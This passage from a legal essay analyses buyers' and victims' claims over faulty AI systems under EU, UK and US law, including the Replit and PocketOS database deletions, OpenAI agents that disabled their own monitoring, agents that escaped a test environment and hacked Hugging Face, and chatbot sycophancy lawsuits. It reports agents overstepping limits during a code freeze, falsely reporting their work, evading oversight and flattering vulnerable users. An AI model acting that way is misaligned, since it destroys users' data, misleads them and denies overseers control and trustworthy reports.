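Article 8 of the directive requires a continuous service to conform for as long as the contract lasts, and the trader must supply the updates needed for this. The consumer does not have to work out which version caused the problem. This may be the directive's greatest practical advantage for users of AI, because a chatbot's customers often do not know that the model behind it has changed.

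Article 19 covers changes beyond those needed to keep the service in conformity. The trader may make such a change only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason for it, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the trader informs the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the trader must also give reasonable notice in advance, and the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days. The consumer cannot end the contract on this ground if the trader lets them keep the old version at no extra cost.

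If the trader in Ghent switched to a cheaper model in February without notice, and false reports rose from one in 2,000 to one in 200, the lack of notice probably breached Article 19. The trader would find it hard to explain a tenfold increase in false reports as the result of routine maintenance. But to show the increase, the customer would need records from before and after the switch, and those are probably on the trader's computers.

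### Product liability from 9 December 2026

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers harm caused by a product rather than a buyer's disappointment with it. An injured person can sue the manufacturer without having a contract with it or proving carelessness. Products now expressly include software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product.

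The date of supply matters much less under these rules. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if the defect is due to software or a missing safety update within its control. Developers can update a hosted model at any time, so they would rarely have this defence.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier, partly through disclosure. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to produce relevant evidence in a form people can understand. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

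The other is a set of presumptions, which the defendant may rebut. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage. It must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point is at least likely.

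A system that runs smoothly while pursuing the wrong aim may not show an obvious malfunction, such as the directive preamble's example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The legal scholar Mindy Duffourc argues, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), that AI products make the usual test hard to apply because they show "behavior" where traditional products have static conditions. Victims of such systems will therefore depend more on the presumption for excessive difficulty. The preamble makes this presumption easier to use by not requiring victims to explain which features of an AI system make their case hard to prove.

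The EU Court of Justice had already moved in this direction in *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a vaccine case. Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains that the ruling allowed national courts to infer both defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on how to interpret the new directive's presumptions.

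These advantages do not apply to most of the losses that a misaligned assistant causes. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself, property used exclusively for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes. A neighbour whose assistant corrupted her family photographs could claim, but the invoice firm cannot recover its payment to a fraudster, and the woman in Ghent cannot recover her gym fees.

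The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but a May 2026 correction changed the date. A model already on sale stays under the old rules, but a new model released the following January will probably count as a new product.

Each member state has to pass its own law by 9 December, and many will be late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November, but the bill's proposed starting date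 is 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so claimants in a late state may have to wait for the new presumptions.

Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which might make the presumptions easier to obtain there. Courts may have to decide whether that is allowed, since the directive generally forbids states from adopting more or less generous rules.

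The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission defended the withdrawal in October 2026 after lawmakers called for the proposal to be revived.

### The Law Commission's proposals

Britain may adopt some similar rules. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and runs until 14 January 2027. The Commission provisionally proposes to extend the Consumer Protection Act 1987 to software and AI systems, however they reach the customer, and to give courts a clearer framework for deciding what counts as a defect. It also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. Under these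 proposals, claimants could recover for destroyed or corrupted data.

The December 2025 terms of reference for the Law Commission's *Product Liability* review give the reasons for changing the rules on proof. AI can be opaque even to its developers, and its autonomy and adaptiveness may make a defect hard to prove. The present law assesses a product at the time of supply, so there may also be no claim for a defect that arises later.

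If "exceptional" covers only products that baffle every expert, an ordinary chatbot user gains little. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act, so the existing rules will apply to claimants in Great Britain for some time. Northern Ireland, by contrast, must implement the new EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The proposals concern harm from unsafe products, so even if Parliament adopts all of them, a British business suing over the quality of its AI agent will still have to prove its case in the ordinary way.

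### Evidence of a fault that may not recur

An expert can demonstrate a plain arithmetic bug in front of both sides because the program gives the same wrong total whenever it runs on the same data. An AI agent may produce a false report on Tuesday and a true one on Wednesday from an identical request, so the buyer needs a record of the run that produced the false report.

The best evidence is a record that the agent did not write. Suppose the invoice agent reports that it compared a supplier's bank details at 10.42. If the log of the firm's own accounts database shows no query at that time, the report was false. The agent's later explanation of what happened is much weaker evidence, because it comes from the system that wrote the false report.

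The buyer should also record the model version, the date, the exact request, the documents supplied with it, the results other software returned, and any settings that control how random the output is. Some suppliers make this easier by letting business customers choose a dated version of a model and stay on it for a time. The supplier usually adds its own hidden instructions to each request, and the buyer may need a court order to see them.

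With these records, an expert can replay the request many times to estimate how often the system fails on it, although the replays cannot show what happened in the original run. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, the expert can test only its successor, which may behave quite differently. A careful buyer would ask for a contract term requiring the supplier to keep old versions available for expert testing for about a year after withdrawing them.

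An investigation like this is out of proportion to a €20 subscription. Crown Office Chambers' *How will the Law Commission's consumer class actions project alter the litigation* (2026) says that product claims may need detailed statistical or expert analysis just to establish whether there is a real problem, while each claim may be fairly small. In April 2026 the Law Commission began a separate project on consumer class actions, which could eventually let customers share the cost of such an investigation.

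### What a sample can prove

Suppose the supplier's expert replays 300 invoices and finds no false report. This does not show that the rate is zero. The usual way to express what it does show is a 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate at which a clean result would still occur one time in 20. If *p* is the chance of failure in each run and the runs are independent, the bound is the solution of

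(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of runs. The result is therefore compatible with nearly one false report in 100, twice the rate that the firm complains of.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that an agent with a 1 in 200 failure rate gets this result |
|---|---|---|
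| 100 | 2.95% | 61% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 22% |
| 600 | 0.50% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | under 0.001% |

A trader that wants to prove a failure rate below one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. Article 12 requires the trader to prove conformity, so a few hundred successful replays may not be enough, at least if the acceptable failure rate is very low.

The buyer can use the same mathematics. Suppose the supplier stated that its agent fails in at most 1% of runs, and the buyer's expert finds five failures in 100. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of five or more failures would be about 0.3%, so either the buyer was very unlucky or the supplier's figure was wrong.

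The 0.3% is the chance of a result this bad if the supplier's figure is right. Lawyers could easily misread it as the chance that the supplier's figure is right. The standard 95% range for five failures in 100 runs is about 1.6% to 11.3%, so the buyer has good evidence that the true rate exceeds 1% but hasn't proved that it is 5%.

The supplier should ask how the buyer chose the 100 runs. If the buyer's expert tried 50 sets of 100 and reported only the worst, there is about a 16% chance that at least one set would contain five or more failures, even if the true failure rate is 1%. The supplier should also ask whether the runs were independent and resembled the work the agent was bought to do. The simplest protection is for both experts to agree on the test cases and the number of runs before they start, and to disclose every result.

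A civil judge needs only to find a fact more likely than not, so a buyer does not have to reach the 95% confidence level that scientists conventionally use. A smaller sample may be persuasive alongside other evidence, such as the supplier's internal tests or complaints from other customers.

### Why a rate does not prove one loss

As in the Vioxx case, even a precisely measured failure rate does not establish what caused a particular loss. Suppose the firm proves that its agent skips one bank check in 200, and the agent has paid a forged invoice. Suppose also that the check, when made, misses one forgery in ten because the fraudster has changed the supplier's details in the firm's records too. Out of 1,000 forged invoices, the agent would pay the five it did not check and about 100 of the 995 it did, so fewer than one in 20 of these payments would result from a skipped check.

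On those figures, the firm has proved the defect but would probably lose its claim for the payment. If the check missed only one forgery in 1,000, the agent would pay five forgeries because it skipped the check and about one that the check missed, so a skipped check would be the likely cause of the payment. The agent's rate of false reports is the same in both cases, and the answer changes because of the check's accuracy, which has nothing to do with the defect.

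If a log records that the agent skipped the check on the payment, the firm only has to show that the check would probably have caught the forgery.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In a dispute over logs, a judge must also decide how far to trust a computer's records. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that section on the Law Commission's advice, leaving courts with an older common-law presumption about mechanical instruments.

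The Post Office's Horizon accounting system showed how badly this could go wrong. ICL, which St Albans had sued, developed Horizon and later took the name of its Japanese owner, Fujitsu. When the system showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran it. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in Horizon-related cases.

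The burden of proof caused similar harm in a civil case. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, had repeatedly called the Post Office's helpline about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and he could not afford a lawyer for the trial. In 2007 the judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch accounts, he had to show they were wrong, which he could not do without Fujitsu's technical records. He lost, and costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

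More than 500 subpostmasters later sued the Post Office together in *Bates v Post Office*. They used expert evidence and Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing, to show that bugs had caused false shortfalls. Mr Justice Fraser held in December 2019 that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

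By analogy, a customer who signs a monthly statement that an AI agent's work is correct may create evidence against itself. The supplier could also rely on the presumption if its log records that the agent made a check. But evidence of a fault rebuts the presumption. A buyer who has already shown that the agent makes false reports has good reason to ask the supplier to prove that the log is accurate, particularly if the agent wrote any part of it. A log that ordinary software writes automatically deserves more trust, but it can also be wrong, as Horizon's records were.

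Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. The consultation focused on evidence that software generates, as opposed to text messages, photographs and other material that a device merely stores. Its questions were about criminal proceedings, so such a reform would not directly change the rule for a buyer who sues a supplier.

Like Castleton, AI users face an opponent who holds the evidence. A 2025 legal analysis by the law firm and consultancy AWO for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that people harmed by AI assistants would struggle to obtain the evidence they need for a claim. *Empowering people to hold tech accountable*, by the think tank IPPR, argues more broadly that British civil procedure thwarts claims against technology companies, whose systems are already opaque.

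A consumer in Britain or the EU can use data protection law to ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, which should normally include their conversations with a chatbot. Those records may be enough to prove what the chatbot told them, but they will not usually reveal the developer's test results or how often other customers received the same false answer. The consumer needs a court order to get that information. A business can negotiate access to logs and test results before it signs the contract.

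## The Replit database deletion and agents that use forbidden means

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was paying to build an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code from plain-English instructions. Lemkin runs SaaStr, which organises events and an online community for founders of software companies, and he posted about the project on X almost daily. According to those posts, the agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing, and then gave false accounts of what it had done.

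### Nine days on Replit

According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin wanted to make "a commercial grade app" by vibe coding, which means describing the software and letting an AI write it. Replit called its platform "the safest place for vibe coding" on its website. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin built all of it inside Replit, which supplied both the agent and the database.

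Gizmodo reports that, before the deletion, the agent wrote a fake algorithm that made the system appear to work, and that on day seven it described itself as "lazy and deceptive". Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), and had also told it to freeze the code. The freeze was evidently an instruction to the agent rather than a lock on the database. On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the production database, which held the live data, at the end of the previous day.

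Dhaka Stream reports the loss of records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent apologised for a "catastrophic failure". It also wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that undid database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, pointed to the same feature, and Lemkin got the data back.

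Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". Replit then separated the development database from the live one and made rollbacks safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reports that Replit also refunded Lemkin. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin kept using the platform after what he called "mega improvements".

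Lemkin did not publish the full prompts, according to The Stack, which also doubts that the database was a production database in the usual sense. Reports also disagree about the fake data. Leo's Lightbulbs treats about 4,000 fake user accounts as an attempt to hide the deletion, but Tom's Hardware lists fake data among the problems Lemkin had already encountered by day eight. The timing would matter in court, because fake data looks like concealment if it followed the deletion but is a warning the customer ignored if it came first.

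### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 a similar failure hit PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. PocketOS used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in a test copy of the system when some login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

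The agent deleted the volume using an access token, a kind of password for software, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so both disappeared in nine seconds.

The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway later recovered all the data and changed its system so that customers can undo such a deletion for 48 hours. Crane had written that PocketOS was in contact with lawyers, but Tom's Hardware later reported that PocketOS and Railway were working together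 to improve Railway's tools. No contract claim appears to have followed either incident.

### Three complaints about one deletion

Suppose an English firm buys a service like Replit's, loses its customer records in the same way, and sues. It has three separate complaints: the agent deleted the database, it did so during a freeze, and it then reported that nobody could restore the data.

Without the code freeze, the deletion would be harder to complain about. A coding agent has to delete things to be useful, and the supplier could say that this one made a poor technical judgment, as programmers sometimes do. The freeze largely removes that defence, because an agent told to change nothing has no room to judge which changes are sensible.

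PocketOS had a less complete instruction. The rule its agent later quoted prohibited destructive Git commands, which affect the stored history of a program's code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume at a hosting company is far worse, but it is not a Git command, so a supplier could argue that no rule covered it. A court would probably find that a firm that forbids an agent to destroy code unless asked has obviously not allowed it to destroy the firm's data.

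The false report can cause a separate loss. If the firm could have restored its records in a minute, but believed the agent and paid staff £8,000 to re-enter them, the report caused the £8,000 loss. Under a strict promise, as with the misleading clutch warning, the firm would not have to prove dishonesty.

Railway's record of the deletion request is much better evidence than the agent's written explanation, which Crane treats as a confession.

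### The description of the product

A product has to match its description. Section 13 of the Sale of Goods Act 1979 makes this a separate promise for goods, but for a hosted service it depends on the words of the contract.

The firm would first rely on the slogan "the safest place for vibe coding". The supplier would call this ordinary boasting and would probably be right, because English courts enforce an advertisement only if a reasonable reader would take it as a serious promise. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co* (1893), a company offered £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. It had to pay, partly because its advertisement said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show that it was sincere. The word "safest" is too vague to establish what a platform must do. The slogan might still influence what a reasonable buyer expects, and it makes it harder for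 the supplier to argue that safety was not part of the bargain.

Cursor's documentation was more definite. Crane quotes its statement that "Destructive Guardrails" can stop commands that could alter or destroy production environments. The agent deleted PocketOS's volume with such a command. Cursor could argue that "can" is not a guarantee, and Crane mentions safety rules in the project's settings but not whether PocketOS had switched on the guardrails. If it had, and if the documentation formed part of the contract, PocketOS would probably have won a claim that the product did not match its description.

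### A purpose that includes later instructions

The firm does not need the freeze itself to count as a purpose of the product, because it bought the product to carry out later instructions. The supplier can argue that the firm ordered the freeze days after signing up, and that the water-pipe case, *Murphy*, shows that a buyer cannot add a purpose after the contract. But carrying out later instructions was already a purpose when the firm signed up. Similarly, a motorist does not tell the dealer about each turn in advance, but a car that does not respond to the steering wheel is unfit for a purpose the dealer knew about on the day of the sale.

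The parties could more easily dispute whether the purpose included looking after live data. Lemkin's project was partly an experiment, and a supplier could say that it offered a tool for making prototypes. That argument would be difficult for a platform that supplies a database with its agent and invites customers to run finished apps on it. If the supplier knew that businesses kept real records on its platform, the firm would probably win on fitness. A firm that has to rely on the common-law term from *St Albans* could use the same facts to show what both sides intended, provided the small print does not contradict it.

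PocketOS could have made a similar argument against its host, Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Railway had been promoting AI coding agents to its customers. Railway could therefore hardly claim that it expected only careful human programmers to use its system.

### Limits and truthful reports as part of ordinary quality

The promise of general quality does not depend on what the firm told its supplier, so a court would ask what any buyer expects of an agent. People give an agent access to their systems so they don't have to watch every step, and that only works if the agent stays within its limits and reports accurately.

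Suppliers advertise these qualities. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes the model as stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, so a supplier can also measure this quality. A supplier would answer that "stronger" is a comparison with an older model, not a promise that the agent never exceeds its authority.

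It would also say that no agent obeys every instruction, because some instructions conflict, some are ambiguous, and developers deliberately train models to refuse others. This is a good answer to the claim that an agent must do whatever its user asks. It is much less convincing for instructions that limit what the agent may do, because an agent can nearly always obey an instruction to change nothing by stopping.

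Some agents treat an instruction as permission to do something quite different. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) summarises two incidents that OpenAI described in October 2026 from its own coding work. One agent, told not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat app, took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. Another removed a program's monitoring to make the program match a different version of the code, then told the user that it had not removed it. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards.

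AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" and was still trying to determine whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. The agents were working on internal jobs, so no buyer had a claim.

A buyer with a strict promise could rely on either explanation. A reasonable person told "don't send messages" would not turn off the burglar alarm, so the product has handled the instruction badly whatever the cause. The cause matters more when the supplier offers a fix, because clearer wording might cure overzealousness but would do little about a tendency to evade monitoring.

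The disclosure could also help suppliers, who will argue that a reasonable buyer now expects some of this behaviour. But as the pacemaker case showed, that defence covers only the ordinary risk. The firm would probably still persuade a court that staying within limits and reporting truthfully are part of an agent's ordinary quality. A single deletion might not prove that this agent fell short of that standard. Nine days of posts about the agent breaking freezes would be much better evidence, although the supplier would use the same posts to blame the customer.

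### Reasonable care and the system around the model

If a court treats the platform as a service, the supplier may owe only reasonable care and skill. Taylor Wessing's *AI disputes in action* (2025) imagines a council whose AI traffic system starts causing accidents. The contract promises "safe, intelligent traffic management", and a court would have to decide whether the supplier guaranteed that result or only promised to take care. The law firm adds that the standard of care for an AI developer is unsettled, so judges would depend on experts and any existing industry standards.

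The firm would do best to direct its claim at the platform around the model, where it has a fair chance of proving carelessness. The supplier would argue that no amount of care can make a language model follow instructions every time. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the model had access to the live data. Programmers have long kept the database they experiment on separate from the one their customers use. This precaution works however badly the model behaves, and Replit adopted it after the deletion.

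The later fix would have limited value as evidence. An English judge could treat it as evidence that the precaution was practical, but not as an admission that leaving it out was careless. In the United States, the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevent a claimant from using later repairs to prove negligence or a defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them.

A bolder argument is that the agent's own conduct counts as the supplier's carelessness. If a human contractor wiped a client's records during a freeze, the contractor's employer would have to pay. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) similarly says that businesses using agents to deal with consumers are responsible for them as they are for employees, even if another company supplied the agent. But this guidance covers consumer protection law and does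 not establish that a supplier owes its business customers the care a human programmer would take.

### The customer's share of the blame

In his post about the deletion, Lemkin said he had been excited to get back to work "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". In a lawsuit, the supplier would cite that sentence as evidence that he knew the agent ignored code freezes and kept using it anyway.

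*Lambert v Lewis* (1981) shows that such knowledge can defeat a buyer's claim. A farmer kept using a towing hitch for months after its locking mechanism had broken, and the trailer came loose and caused a fatal accident. The hitch's design was already faulty when the dealer sold it, but the House of Lords held that the farmer could not recover his share of the damages from the dealer because he had kept using a hitch he should have known was broken.

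The firm could reply that editing a page during a freeze gives little warning that an agent will destroy a database. That is a reasonable answer for the deletion but a weaker one for the false report, because the agent had already called its own work deceptive and anyone who checked the quick-start guide would have found the rollback. Even so, a supplier is in a weak position to complain that a customer believed its product. In *St Albans* the council was entitled to trust ICL's assurance that a fix was coming, although that assurance came from an employee, not the product.

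In English law, the effect of a customer's carelessness depends on which kind of promise the supplier broke. Suppose the firm loses £50,000 and is 40% to blame. If the supplier breached a duty of care that also exists in negligence, the court can reduce the award to £30,000. If the supplier broke a strict promise, the court cannot divide the loss. In *Barclays Bank v Fairclough Building* (1994), the Court of Appeal refused to reduce a bank's damages even though the bank had failed to supervise the contractor cleaning its asbestos roofs. The firm would therefore receive the full £50,000, or nothing if its own conduct was the real cause of the loss, as in *Lambert*.

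A customer who gives an agent access to a system does not permit it to destroy that system. PocketOS left a powerful token in a file that its agent could read, but this did not authorise the agent to delete data, just as a householder who leaves car keys on the kitchen table has not given the decorator permission to sell the car. The token was also more powerful than PocketOS realised. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway offered narrower tokens but did not make it obvious which one to choose.

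PocketOS had a weaker case over its backups. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deleted all its backups, though Crane complains that this was "buried". In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April 2026, a Railway employee told another customer that the company's API documentation described such deletions as permanent. Railway could therefore defend itself much as IBM did against Southwark, by showing that the product did what its manual described. A business that keeps its only recent backup next to the original would struggle to recover the whole cost of losing both, at least from a supplier that had clearly explained the arrangement.

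Suppliers may also require the customer to supervise the system. In Taylor Wessing's example, the contract obliges the council to maintain human oversight and to stop the system after any serious incident. The firm suggests that a court should ask whether oversight was practically feasible and whether the customer had enough information and control to provide it. Nobody could have supervised a deletion that took nine seconds and required no confirmation, but a customer who sees problems for nine days has plenty of time to stop the system.

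PocketOS's two suppliers would also have blamed each other. Cursor could have said that Railway should have asked for confirmation, and Railway could have said that it obeyed a properly authorised request. Under English law, a breach does not have to be the only cause of a loss. If both companies had broken their contracts and both breaches were effective causes, PocketOS could have recovered its full loss from either, leaving them to divide the liability between themselves. But since Railway restored the data, that loss would mostly be the cost of the disruption.

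### Outsiders with no contract

The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS, but probably none with Cursor or Railway. A contract ordinarily gives rights only to the parties who made it, a rule called privity. Each person in the chain therefore has to claim against the next, so a driver left without a car would claim against the rental firm, and the rental firm against PocketOS.

People outside the chain of sale have no fitness for purpose claim against anyone when an agent harms them. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) summarises allegations that the agents carried out 17,600 actions over two and a half days. OpenAI had not sold the agents to Hugging Face, so it had made Hugging Face no promise about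 their quality.

Legislation has loosened the privity rule, but not enough to help people whom an agent hacks. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term is meant to benefit that person and the contract identifies them by name or description. Commercial contracts often exclude the Act, and they are unlikely to identify such people. The widest version of section 2-318 of the Uniform Commercial Code extends a seller's warranties to anyone the goods might reasonably be expected to affect, but only if there has been a sale.

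On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, relying instead on public law. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) lists the grounds as public nuisance, which concerns conduct that endangers the public, and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither ground requires a contract with the defendant. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

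Bonta's allegations still overlap with those a disappointed buyer might make. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the complaint describes models that fail to follow instructions, deceive their monitors and attack other companies, and calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. But the state wants penalties, changes to OpenAI's practices and the profits from those practices, none of which would in itself compensate Hugging Face. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim, for example in negligence. English courts seldom compensate purely financial losses in negligence, and many American courts are also reluctant to.

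The result could be different if a paying customer told its agent to stay within the customer's own systems and the agent then broke into another company's. The other company might sue the customer, who could then try to recover the damages from the supplier, as the farmer in *Lambert* tried to recover from the dealer. To succeed where the farmer failed, the customer would need to show that it had no reason to expect the agent to ignore the limit.

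## The ChatGPT and Character.AI lawsuits and harm by design

No customer appears to have sued over the deleted databases, but many families in the United States have sued over chatbots. They say that the chatbots held fluent conversations, as their makers intended, and that these conversations drew users into dependence, delusion or suicide. Most of these claims are in tort, the law of wrongs that do not depend on a contract, so they do not directly test the implied promises of quality and fitness. Judges must still consider whether a chatbot that works can be defective.

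### Garcia v Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, in April 2023. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out the account of his mother, Megan Garcia. She alleged that within a few months he was addicted to the app and felt he had fallen in love with a character based on a queen from *Game of Thrones*. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. He became withdrawn, and a therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it and told the character he could come home to it, and it urged him to do so. He killed himself moments later.

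Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage she had to assume the facts Garcia alleged were true, so she did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused Sewell's death.

Florida holds makers strictly liable for injuries from defective products, but the rule's examples are physical things such as cars and chairs. American courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. For example, they have rejected claims that a violent video game inspired a killing. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product when a man said it had distracted a driver who hit him. His complaint was about how the app worked, not about any idea in it.

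Conway drew the same line, holding that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia objected to what the characters said about sex and suicide, but also to how the company had built the app, which did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms.

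That distinction is easier to apply to an age check than to a mannerism. A nervous "Uhm" reaches the user only as text, but Conway counted the characters' human mannerisms as design. Later claimants can argue by the same reasoning that a chatbot's tendency to agree with users is part of its design.

She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed AI technology and tailored computing services. Google responded that it did not design or manage the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. If other courts accept the theory, an injured user could sue the developer of a model inside someone else's chatbot. Under sales law, the claim would usually have to pass along the chain of contracts.

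No appeals court reviewed the ruling. Conway refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, and in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the dispute.

### The ChatGPT suits

The largest group of cases is against OpenAI in California. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco Superior Court order of 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy brought together 12 suits from several courts and paused them until a judge was assigned to manage them all. The pause covered legal challenges to the complaints, so the order did not consider the merits of the claims. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that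 there were about two dozen suits by late July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more.

The petition to join the cases alleged that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependency through a memory that stored intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the theory as a criticism of systems optimised to please, which tell vulnerable people what they want to hear and confirm their biases.

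One of seven suits filed together in November 2025 concerns Zane Shamblin, who was 23. His parents allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to the model GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). In a press release quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". No court has yet decided whether that is true.

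Another suit concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her and then himself. His estate sued separately in federal court over his own death. In another procedural ruling, a federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause the estate's case while the state case continued, because he doubted the state case would resolve everything in the federal one (Daily Journal, 2026).

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

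OpenAI's own account of a bad update is better evidence that training can make a model sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said it released a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding replies that score well on several measures. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. People often prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

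Before the release, the new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, much as the British Standard for carbon dioxide had no test for benzene. OpenAI released the new version anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

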